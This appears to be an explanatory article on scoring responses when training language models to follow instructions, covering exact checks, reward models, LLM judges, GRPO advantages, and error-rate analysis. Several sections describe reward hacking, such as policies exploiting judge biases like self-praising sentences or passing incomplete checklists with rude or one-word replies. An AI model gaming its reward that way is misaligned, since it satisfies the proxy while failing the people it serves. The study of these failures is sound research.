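# Exact checks, learned reward models and biased judges in training language models to follow open-ended instructions

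## Instructions that a program can check and instructions that it cannot

Reinforcement learning is one of the standard methods for teaching a language model to follow instructions. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics, the score can come from comparing an answer with a known solution. A request for a friendly letter has no known solution, so the score must come from a small program that tests whatever can be checked mechanically, a neural network trained on human preferences, or a second language model acting as grader. Each of these measures something a little different from what the instruction's writer wanted, and training widens the difference.

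Consider this prompt:

> Write a reply to a customer whose order came late. Use at most 120 words, include the word "refund" once, and use no exclamation marks. Be friendly, and deal with the customer's complaint.

Three of its requirements are hard constraints, meaning that a program can check them. The whole test fits in one line of Python:

```
len(reply.split()) <= 120 and reply.lower().count("refund") == 1 and "!" not in reply
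```

A deterministic program like this, which returns pass or fail, is an exact check. Whoever writes one still has to make choices, such as whether "refunded" should count as an occurrence of "refund", as it does in this version.

"Be friendly" is a soft constraint, which takes interpretation to check. Dealing with the complaint is the task itself, the reason for writing the letter, rather than a constraint on how to write it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) also separates the two, defining the problem as performing a task while meeting output constraints. *LIFT* (2026), a benchmark of document-drafting tasks, requires a response to both satisfy its constraints and serve its purpose.

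Whether a requirement is hard or soft depends on its wording as much as on its subject. "Keep it short" is soft, but rewording it as "at most 120 words" makes it hard. *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a training method for instruction following, counts a requirement as hard if a script or a pattern match could measure compliance. Some requirements look countable but fail that test. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a model decides which requirements to turn into code. One of the paper's worked examples asks whether a course plan includes two mid-term exams and a final, and the correct decision is to write no code, since a plan can describe its exams in many ways. Other requirements need both a language model and a program. To test whether an abstract has at least 100 words, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, have a language model find the abstract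 and then a program count the words.

### How a score changes the policy

A widely used algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For one prompt, the policy writes a group of responses. Pyatkin and colleagues use 16 per prompt, as do Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*. Each response $i$ in the group gets a reward $r_i$. To turn it into an advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, $\mu$, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$:

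$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the late customer, and two of them pass all three exact checks. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, and every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each passing reply gets an advantage of +1, and each failing reply gets −1. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the passing replies and lowers it for those in the failing replies. Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

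The advantages depend only on how scores differ within the group. If a learned scorer gave the same four replies 0.52, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.50, the mean would be 0.51, the standard deviation 0.01, and the advantages again +1, +1, −1 and −1. A tiny difference in score can therefore move the policy as much as a large one if nothing else separates the responses.

If all four replies fail, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. This happens often when a prompt has many constraints. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) tests a variant of GRPO built for this problem. Before training, the model satisfied every constraint on fewer than 10% of prompts once they had four constraints. On prompts with five, it satisfied every constraint about 12% of the time after training with ordinary GRPO and about 20% with the variant.

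Partial credit is another remedy. If two replies in the group pass two of the three checks and the other two pass only one, an all-or-nothing reward gives all four replies zero. Averaging over the checks gives rewards of 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, as before. *STAIF* (2026) averages over the hard constraints, while *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model after its initial pre-training, gives a reward only when a response meets every condition on its list.

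### Four sources of a score

An exact check takes almost no compute and gives the same result on the same text every time, but it works only for requirements that someone can express as code, mostly length, format and keywords. A consistent result can also be wrong. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports an audit of 25,000 checks in which, leaving aside known discrepancies, reimplemented code agreed with the original in 99.98% of cases. In one of those discrepancies, the checker counted eight sentences in a response with five sentences of prose and a block of code, because it split the code at its full stops.

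A preference reward model is trained on comparisons between pairs of responses to assign a single number to any response to any prompt. It takes much less compute than a large judge because it processes the response once and generates no text. Its scores are repeatable, but they come with no explanation.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade responses. It covers as wide a range of instructions as a reward model, and a designer can change what it grades by rewriting the prompt. However, it is slower, and its scores can vary between runs. To reduce this variation, the checklist study averaged 25 sampled scores for each requirement.

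A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each graded separately and then combined into one score. If the items are pass-or-fail, the rubric is a checklist. For the customer reply, it might include the three exact checks, a question about tone and a question about whether the letter addresses the late delivery. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) puts such questions to a model one at a time and accepts only yes or no. A person or a model has to write a list for every prompt, and each added criterion means more grading. In the checklist study, scoring pairs of responses to 130,000 instructions took about four days on eight H100 GPUs. Cutting the samples from 25 to 5 saved more than half the time, but results on one of the three instruction-following benchmarks became less consistent.

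The same study prints scores from all four sources side by side. Every scale except the reward model's runs from 0 to 100.

| Response | Exact check | Preference reward model | LLM judge, one overall score | LLM judge, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Spanish translation of a greeting | 100 | 25.5 | 100 | 95.2 |
| Garbled fragments in several languages | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| A sound sentence containing "dense" | 100 | 33.1 | 100 | 97.3 |
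| Another sound sentence containing "dense" | 100 | 8.0 | 100 | 96.6 |

The exact check and the overall judge both gave full marks to gibberish. The reward model scored the gibberish low, but it also gave very different scores to two sentences that satisfy the request about equally well. These are hand-picked cases in a paper that argues for checklists, so they illustrate the failures but don't measure how common they are.

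Peng and colleagues tested how often each scoring method could pick which of two responses better followed an instruction. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, code picked correctly 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, 31.5%. When it broke only soft constraints, code was correct 13.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.1%. Three of these figures are below the 50% that guessing would give, presumably because ties counted as misses. QwQ-32B was especially poor at judging length and keywords, which code handles best.

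### How exact checks entered training

The first widely adopted method for training models to follow instructions used no exact checks. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected human comparisons between responses, fitted a reward model to them, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score highly on it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as reducing varied, context-dependent human values to one uncalibrated number.

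Exact checks began as a way to evaluate models. IFEval, a benchmark from Google researchers in 2023, consists of about 500 prompts built from 25 types of checkable instruction, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. It checks responses with short Python functions because human evaluation was slow and hard to reproduce, and grading by a language model could be biased.

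*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, turned this kind of test into a training signal. It introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the score, as a final stage of training for mathematics and precise instruction following. One of its published training sets consists solely of IFEval-style constraints. In a comparison by Pyatkin and colleagues, that stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score only slightly, from 81.1 to 82.4. Later runs with more varied constraints did far better on the same benchmark, so the small gain is better explained by the specifics of that first attempt than by a general limit of exact checks.

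Program-checkable constraints remain appealing because a developer can produce any number of training prompts by attaching them at random to ordinary tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, draws one to five constraints per prompt from 37 types modelled on IFEval's, excludes 13 conflicting pairs, and keeps a response only if it passes every check. The checks filter examples for pre-training, with no judge involved. *Rufus-Air* instead uses 14,000 Python-checkable prompts for reinforcement learning.

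Exact checks also address a real weakness in language models. *WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on requests from real users and found that they consistently had trouble with length constraints. Models often already have some ability that training can reinforce. When Peng and colleagues gave two models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt, the share of prompts with at least one correct answer was more than 20% higher than with a single attempt. Reinforcement learning needs such successes in its samples before it can make them more frequent.

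In 2025 researchers began to bring soft constraints into the same training loop. Peng and colleagues, who objected that the Tulu 3 recipe neglected soft constraints, checked hard constraints with code and soft ones with a reasoning model, then averaged the two results. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) trained a small classifier for the soft constraints. Its labels need no human annotation, because a response written with a constraint in the prompt should satisfy that constraint better than one written without it. *STAIF* uses preference training for soft constraints first, then RLVR for hard ones. Work on hard constraints also continued, notably with IFBench, a set of 58 new checkable constraint types from Pyatkin and colleagues.

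### How much of what users ask is checkable

Real requests tend to mix instructions that a program can check with instructions that it cannot, as *ComplexIF* (2026) observes in criticising benchmarks that test only one kind. The proportion of each kind is surprisingly hard to establish.

WildIFEval contains 7,523 requests that people typed into a public chatbot site, broken down into 24,731 constraints. The most common types concern what content to include, avoid or emphasise. Length and format constraints, where exact checks are strongest, are less common. Lior and colleagues do not report what share of the constraints a program could verify, and they used a language model to grade all of them, including word limits. The collection is also not a random sample of chatbot use. It leaves out coding and non-English requests, and keeps only the tenth of the remainder that a filter most confidently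 classed as constrained.

Qi and colleagues took 707 instructions, averaging 11.9 constraints each, from 50 working agent applications. Semantic constraints were the largest class, but that class includes required keywords, so it is not the same as soft constraints.

Three other sources allow an actual number:

- *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a study of models that develop ideas over several turns, found that a program could test 104 of its 234 hard constraints, or 44.4%. The study uses "hard" more loosely, for requirements that may still need interpretation.
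- In the dataset built for *STAIF*, 53% of constraints are hard and 47% soft.
- *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) extracted 1.78 code-checkable constraints per prompt from a sample of VerInstruct, the training set that Peng and colleagues built. They count 6.2 constraints of all kinds per prompt, which would put the checkable share near 29%. The two counts come from different extraction procedures, so the ratio is rough.

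The three figures range from roughly 30% to a little over half. None comes from a representative sample of users, and two describe datasets that researchers built for training, where checkable constraints are probably over-represented because they are convenient. The true share in everyday requests could well be lower.

The share of prompts that a program can check in full is even smaller. If 44% of constraints were checkable, each independently of the others, only about 9% of prompts with three constraints would have all three checkable. About 18% would have no checkable constraints, so an exact check could not score them at all. In the remaining 74% or so, it would score only some of the user's constraints.

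A response can satisfy a checkable constraint without serving its purpose. The ideation study excluded required and forbidden terms from its programmatic checks because a proposal may use a term only in a restatement or a denial. The customer prompt has the same weakness, since the sentence "We do not refund late orders" contains "refund" exactly once.

None of these shares includes the request itself. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts that developers embed in software, classes 18.2% of instructions as the central task and the other 81.8% as guidance on style, constraints and formatting. The task is a small share of the instructions, but it is what the user wants done. A reply to the late customer that says only "Refund." passes all three exact checks without properly answering the customer.

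## What reward misspecification and judge bias are

The one-word reply "Refund." gets full marks from three checks that all work as intended. An LLM judge could also give it full marks by wrongly deciding that it deals with the customer's complaint. The reward is the same in both cases, but the two mistakes need different fixes.

The intended reward is the quality the designer wants, which here means a friendly letter that deals with the late order and keeps to the limits. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the two. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call a proxy misspecified if it ranks responses differently from the intended reward. By this definition, a judge that scores every letter two points too high is not misspecified, because the ranking stays the same.

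Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that designers must decide what they intend to reward. In mathematics, a correct answer reached through flawed steps should earn credit if the designer wants correct final answers, but that credit is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning.

### An incomplete criterion and a wrong verdict

Suppose the designer adds an item to the customer-reply checklist: "The letter apologises for the delay and says when the order will arrive." Here are two replies:

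- "We are sorry your order is late. It will arrive on Friday. Next time, read our delivery terms before you demand a refund."
- "We are so sorry about the delay! Our team is looking into your refund."

The rude reply satisfies the new item, so a judge that ticks it is correct. The criterion is incomplete, though, because no item forbids blaming the customer. The apologetic reply gives no arrival date, so a judge that ticks the item for it has returned a wrong verdict on a sound criterion. (The exact check will still catch its exclamation mark.) A more accurate judge would stop crediting the apologetic reply but would still credit the rude one. Gupta and Joshi make the same general point about judges and rubrics, that a better judge fixes only wrong verdicts.

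Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two faults in real training runs on medical and science questions. To isolate wrong verdicts, they compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models that applied the same rubric to the same responses. To isolate incomplete criteria, they had strong models compare responses from before and after training, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the more accurate training judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. The verdict without the rubric is also a proxy, since it comes from language models, but a disagreement this large is hard to attribute to careless application of the rubric.

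Reward misspecification and judge bias can be told apart only when the criterion exists separately from its application. For example, the exact check for "refund" also counts "refunded". That verdict is wrong if the criterion is the instruction, but if the criterion is the code, the check has correctly applied a poor criterion. A preference reward model has no written criterion, so when its scores depart from the intended reward, nobody can say which fault is responsible.

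### Three ways to get a criterion wrong

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty proxies into three types. The paper studied simulated traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game rather than language models, but the types apply easily to language models too.

| Type | What goes wrong | Traffic example | Customer-reply example |
|---|---|---|---|
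| Misweighting | The right qualities have the wrong relative importance | Too small a penalty for acceleration, which raises emissions | Five points for tone and one for dealing with the complaint |
| Ontological | A different quantity stands in for the same concept | Average speed in place of commute time | A count of polite words in place of friendliness |
| Scope | The measurement covers only part of the domain | Speed on highways but not on local streets | Tone graded in the opening sentence only |

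Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine such proxies, and the true reward dropped in five cases. The five included one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones and the only scope example, which is too few to rank the types. In one case, cars had to merge onto a highway from a ramp. Small policy networks let them merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp, which raised average speed because the highway traffic no longer had to make room. Average commute time also rose, because the stopped cars stayed on the ramp.

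The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the settings, including several where hacking occurred. So even if a judge's scores correlate with human ratings on ordinary responses, a designer cannot assume that the score is safe to maximise.

### What it means for a proxy to be hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a fall is possible at all. They compare the average rewards of whole policies. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average intended reward of a policy $\pi$, and $\tilde{J}(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

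$$\tilde{J}(\pi) < \tilde{J}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) > J(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the intended reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, and each policy is a fixed choice of rooms. This incomplete proxy is unhackable, because any increase in it means at least one more rewarded room is cleaned, and the most the owner can lose in exchange is the kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it becomes hackable: cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. In this example, an omission is harmless only if all the omitted things together matter no more than any single thing included. A checklist for the customer reply that leaves out the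 complaint does not meet that condition.

The previously unhackable proxy, which rewards cleaning two rooms, becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, for a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, for a proxy score of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9. The first policy has the higher proxy score but the lower true value.

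The theorem generalises this. It assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, roughly a region in which every action probability can shift slightly in any direction. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them rates every policy the same. The set of all policies that choose actions at random and the set of all policies that come close to the best possible score both satisfy the assumption. But Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, even if it does not reproduce the intended ranking exactly.

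The theorem's assumption suits language models, because they assign probabilities to words and training shifts those probabilities gradually. Under this assumption, even a proxy that ranks every single response correctly can be hacked. Suppose a poor, a decent and an excellent letter have intended rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, and proxy rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1. A policy that always writes the decent letter averages 0.6 on the intended reward and 0.2 on the proxy. A policy that writes the excellent letter half the time and the poor one half the time averages 0.5 on both. The second policy therefore scores higher on the proxy, although the first is better by the intended reward.

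In this example, though, the policy that always writes the excellent letter has the highest proxy score and is also the best policy by the intended reward. The theorem proves only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training moves from the better one to the worse one or that the loss is large. The definition even counts pairs in which the better policy has such a low proxy score that training would be unlikely to find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

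Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, agree that the condition is too restrictive and offer a more practical one. They start from a base policy $\pi_0$, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the intended reward on what the base policy does, and reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy has a lower intended reward than the base policy had. With a correlation of $r$, and standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\tilde{\sigma}$ for the two rewards under the base policy, they prove that

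$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\tilde{J}(\pi) - \tilde{J}(\pi_0)}{\tilde{\sigma}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy, and it grows quickly if the new policy favours outputs that the base policy rarely produced. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of half a standard deviation, the intended reward has risen by at least a quarter of a standard deviation if $\chi^2$ is 0.25. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the bound is negative, so it does not guarantee any improvement.

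Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered this score to 9.16. With the same proxy, the usual penalty for drifting from the base policy raised it to 16.81, and a penalty on $\chi^2$ raised it to 16.94. These gains are small, though, and the "true" reward was itself a learned model that they found a policy could also hack.

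### Judge bias, noise and preference

Judge bias is a systematic tendency to reward features that are not part of the intended quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a judge's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as a sum:

$$\text{score}(x, y) = r^{*}(x, y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

A judge's score is the sum of the intended reward, the judge's combined biases and random noise. Suppose two letters both deserve 6 out of 10, but one contains a sentence praising its own helpfulness, for which the judge tends to add a point. On one run the scores might be 5.7 and 7.2. Averaging 25 independent runs reduces the typical noise to a fifth of its size but doesn't remove the extra point. The policy can also learn to include the sentence because it tends to raise the score, while the noise is random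 and gives the policy nothing to learn.

Because GRPO uses only the differences within a group, a bias that adds a point to every letter has no effect.

We can't solve the equation for $B$ from scores alone, because we observe only the sum. Whatever the designer excludes from the intended reward ends up in the bias term. A judge that lowers scores for exclamation marks scores the customer reply correctly, because its instructions forbid them, but is biased when it scores a birthday card. The judge is the same in both cases, so inspecting it cannot distinguish a bias from a legitimate preference.

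*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by defining bias without a correct score. If a response is changed only on the surface, keeping its factual content and logical structure, an unbiased judge gives both versions the same score on average. The test is practical, but it still assumes that someone knows which features are superficial. Rewriting the customer reply in a cold tone, for example, preserves every fact but makes the letter worse. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) similarly lists sentiment as a bias when emotional tone, rather than correctness, changes a verdict. Tone is irrelevant in its example, a comparison of 0.9 with 0.11, but it is one of the requirements for a letter to an annoyed customer.

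The sum also assumes that the judge gives quality its full weight and then adds something to it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) instead uses a weighted mixture, $\alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is true acceptability and $s$ is a spurious feature. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, a good letter without the spurious feature ($q = 0.8$, $s = 0$) scores 0.56, while a mediocre one with it ($q = 0.5$, $s = 1$) scores 0.65. The mixture seems to fit better when style distracts the judge from content.

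Reward hacking requires optimisation, so neither equation describes it. If a biased judge grades a fixed set of letters once, the only result is some wrong grades. Wang, Hao and colleagues use the term only for training in which the average bias term keeps rising while the intended reward stalls or falls. Training with a biased judge does not always lead to hacking. When they added eight known biases to a judge, the policy never exploited two of them. Hacking can also occur without judge bias, as when a policy learns to write rude letters that correctly pass an incomplete checklist.

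Some training runs count as hacking under one definition but not another. Suppose the intended reward rises from 5 to 7 and then falls to 6 while the proxy reward keeps rising. Hacking began at the peak under Wang, Hao and colleagues' definition, but never occurred under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because 6 is still better than the starting point. The peak is more useful for deciding when to stop training.

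### Three hard cases

**Comparing LLM judges with human raters does not reveal faults that both share.** In the multilingual comparisons of *PARIKSHA* (2024), both people and LLM judges slightly favoured the longer response, people a little more than the judges. Measured against human ratings, those judges therefore had no excess preference for length. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) also uses human ratings as a baseline. It reports that GPT-4 generally preferred longer answers, but notes that those answers may have been better.

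*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* instead defines length bias as favouring longer responses "despite comparable or lower task-related quality", so measuring it requires varying length and quality separately. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that responses carrying more information won more often, so the preference for longer responses is partly a preference for content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on both padded and truncated answers. All five preferred complete answers to truncated ones, with accuracies between 0.88 and 1.00. Claude and GPT-4o also marked down filler, while other judges favoured longer answers regardless of content. A judge can legitimately reward a letter for an extra sentence about the delivery date, but rewarding it for a third apology is a bias, even if a hurried user would do the same.

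Two competent readers can disagree about whether "Hi Sam, so sorry about this" is friendly or flippant. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear guidelines, which better instructions can remove, from disagreement that the task itself produces, which researchers should record. Requiring a single yes or no can also make readers' answers differ for a reason other than these two.

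*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) models this forced choice. If 40% of readers consider the letter friendly, 20% consider it unfriendly and 40% think either answer reasonable, the share of yes answers depends on how the last group chooses. It is 80% if they all answer yes and 50% if three-quarters of them answer no, even though nobody's opinion has changed. A judge that chooses differently from people when both answers are reasonable will look biased in such data, even if it accepts the same answers as reasonable. In the paper's experiment on rating toxicity, the usual way of validating judges picked one that performed 34% worse than the judge selected by the paper's own method.

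So a judge that calls the letter friendly is not wrong if the designer's idea of friendliness allows both readings. But if the designer wants letters that suit both kinds of reader, a judge that always rates them as the informal reader would is biased.

**A response can meet every stated constraint and still ignore the request.** An extreme example is the one-word reply "Refund." to a complaint. The exact checks return correct verdicts on it, so the fault is an incomplete criterion, not judge bias, and the designer can fix it by adding the question "Does this reply deal with the complaint?" If a judge then answers yes for "Refund.", the criterion covers the request but the verdict is wrong, and the fix is a better judge.

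### Whose verdict counts

Each of these cases depends on what the designer intended, and sometimes no fact settles what that ought to be. In one of Pan and colleagues' simulators, an agent gives insulin to a diabetic patient. They treat the expected cost to a low-income patient as the true reward and medical risk as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues reuse the simulator with the roles reversed, so that health is the true reward and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. Both report reward hacking. Neither is mistaken, because nothing in the simulator determines whether health or cost should come first.

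When no fact determines how good a response is, "bias" can only mean a systematic departure from a chosen standard. The most natural standard is the judgment of the person who made the request. The shop owner knows what the letter is for and whether the shop gives refunds, and if the owner likes formal letters, it hardly matters that strangers do not. This standard also suits requests that are purely about personal taste.

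However, people's stated verdicts are less reliable than they look. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from the wording of the question. They suggest that a genuine preference should stay stable over time, survive rewording, predict what the person actually chooses, and fit with related attitudes. A designer could test for stability by showing the owner the same letters again a week later, and could test whether the preference survives rewording by asking the same question in different words. Even a stable preference may come from someone who lacks the knowledge to judge, such as a patient rating medical advice. The owner's preferences may also differ from those of the people who have to read the letters.

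A majority vote among raters depends less on one person's mood, and other researchers can repeat the procedure. It can also be more accurate than a single rater. If five raters each independently have a 70% chance of being right, their majority is right about 84% of the time. This assumes that a correct answer exists. But a shared weakness can make the majority less accurate than a single rater. If padding misleads the raters so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

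A majority vote can hide differences among raters. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so a vote can average answers to different questions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier findings that majority voting can under-represent social groups, and treats choosing how to combine ratings as a value judgement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points to a partial remedy used by courts, which issue binding rulings by majority and record dissents. A reward model that keeps individual ratings can at least distinguish a 5–0 verdict from a 3–2 one.

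Expert judgement after reflection is arguably the best standard where quality depends on knowledge or careful reading. Experts can catch a false medical statement that a pleased patient would miss, and reflection should make raters less likely to favour a response just because it is long. Guerdan and colleagues make this idea usable by defining a rater's "stable response set" as all the answers the rater would consistently endorse when working carefully. The set can contain more than one answer, which suits questions of tone.

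Nobody observes that set directly, though, and careful experts still disagree. Each member of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts typically agree with one another, scoring 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure that balances credit wrongly given against credit wrongly withheld. That is reassuring about the panel, but it means experts still dispute a fair number of verdicts. Expertise also counts for less on questions of taste, such as whether Sam feels well treated.

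Different requirements in the same letter can need different standards. An employee with access to the order should decide whether the promised date is true, and the shop owner should decide whether the letter may offer a refund. Friendliness is best judged by asking several customers and recording any disagreement. A judge that always prefers the warm letter is biased if customers are evenly split between warm and formal letters, but not if nearly all of them prefer the warm one.

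## Why the kind of error matters more than its rate

Once a designer has decided whose verdict counts, anyone can compare a scorer with that standard and count its mistakes. For a pass-or-fail score, two numbers describe them. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad responses that the scorer accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of good responses that it rejects. Youden's index, which statisticians devised for rating diagnostic tests, combines the two:

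$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

$J$ is the share of good responses a scorer accepts minus the share of bad responses it accepts. A perfect scorer has a $J$ of 1. A coin toss accepts half of each, so its $J$ is 0. A scorer that accepts everything also has a $J$ of 0. A scorer that accepts a larger share of bad responses than of good ones has a negative $J$.

### How random errors weaken the learning signal

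Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what GRPO does with a scorer whose errors are random, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the response is good or bad. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that are bad. The derivation takes four steps:

1. A good response earns a reward of 1 with probability $1 - \text{FNR}$, and a bad one with probability $\text{FPR}$. Their average rewards therefore differ by $1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}$, which is $J$.
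2. Across all responses, the average reward is $q = (1-p)(1-\text{FNR}) + p\,\text{FPR} = (1-\text{FNR}) - Jp$.
3. Every reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$.
4. GRPO subtracts the same mean from every reward, which leaves the difference at $J$, and then divides by $\sigma$.

The average advantage of good responses therefore exceeds that of bad ones by

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{good}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{bad}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

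If half the responses are bad and the scorer is perfect, $J$ is 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the gap is 2, which matches the advantages of +1 and −1 for the four customer replies. With an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 10%, $J$ falls to 0.6, $\sigma$ is 0.49 and the gap is 1.22. The policy still moves in the right direction, but with about 40% less force. (The derivation assumes groups large enough for their mean and standard deviation to match the expected values.)

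The sign of $J$ decides the direction of training. In the simplest case Rad and colleagues analyse, with learning rate $\eta$, the share of bad responses changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

If $J$ is above zero, bad responses become rarer until they vanish. If it is zero, training favors neither good nor bad responses, and if it is below zero, bad responses replace good ones. As long as $J$ stays positive, noise slows training but doesn't lower final quality, and halving $J$ roughly doubles the number of steps needed. There are two exceptions. If the policy never produces a good response, training has nothing to reinforce, however accurate the scorer is. And with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, final quality depends on $J$, so noise lowers it however long training lasts.

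Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and randomly flipping the test results. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
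| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of training changed at zero, as predicted. But the experiment lasted only two passes through the data, which is too short to confirm that the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

The formula suggests why the two runs with a $J$ of 0.3 ended at different levels. On a prompt where 87% of responses are bad, $\sigma$ is 0.19 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.44 if they are all false positives, so the gap $J/\sigma$ is 1.55 in the first case and 0.68 in the second. When good responses are rare, rewarding only them keeps $\sigma$ small, which makes the gap larger. The real difference should be smaller, because a scorer that rejected 70% of the good responses would leave most groups of eight with no rewarded response.

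### An exact check and a judge compared

In published tests of error detection, an exact check accepted 18.8% of the responses that violated an instruction, and an LLM judge accepted 79.1%. To calculate $J$ from these false-positive rates, we also need false-negative rates. We assume that each scorer accepts 95% of good responses, which is a false-negative rate of 5%.

$J$ is then 0.95 − 0.188 = 0.762 for the exact check and 0.95 − 0.791 = 0.159 for the judge. If half the policy's responses are bad, the gap between good and bad advantages is 1.54 with the check and 0.47 with the judge. The judge's result depends heavily on the assumption that it accepts 95% of good responses. If it accepted only 79.1% of them, its $J$ would be zero, and below that rate it would train the policy in the wrong direction.

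The 95% assumption supports the following conclusions only if the judge's errors are random. The judge gives about a third of the check's signal, which seems to make training slower but not harmful, and more training could make up the difference.

### How much random noise training tolerates

Training can succeed even when many rewards are wrong, if the errors are random. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions. With 40% reversed, which gives a $J$ of 0.2, the model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5 to a best of 72.02, compared with 75.85 with correct rewards. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training failed.

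The result may reveal more about the model than about noise. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". The same model reached 70.21 before its responses grew long enough to hit the length limit. A model that needs so little information about correctness will also tolerate many wrong rewards. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% reversals, although a $J$ of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

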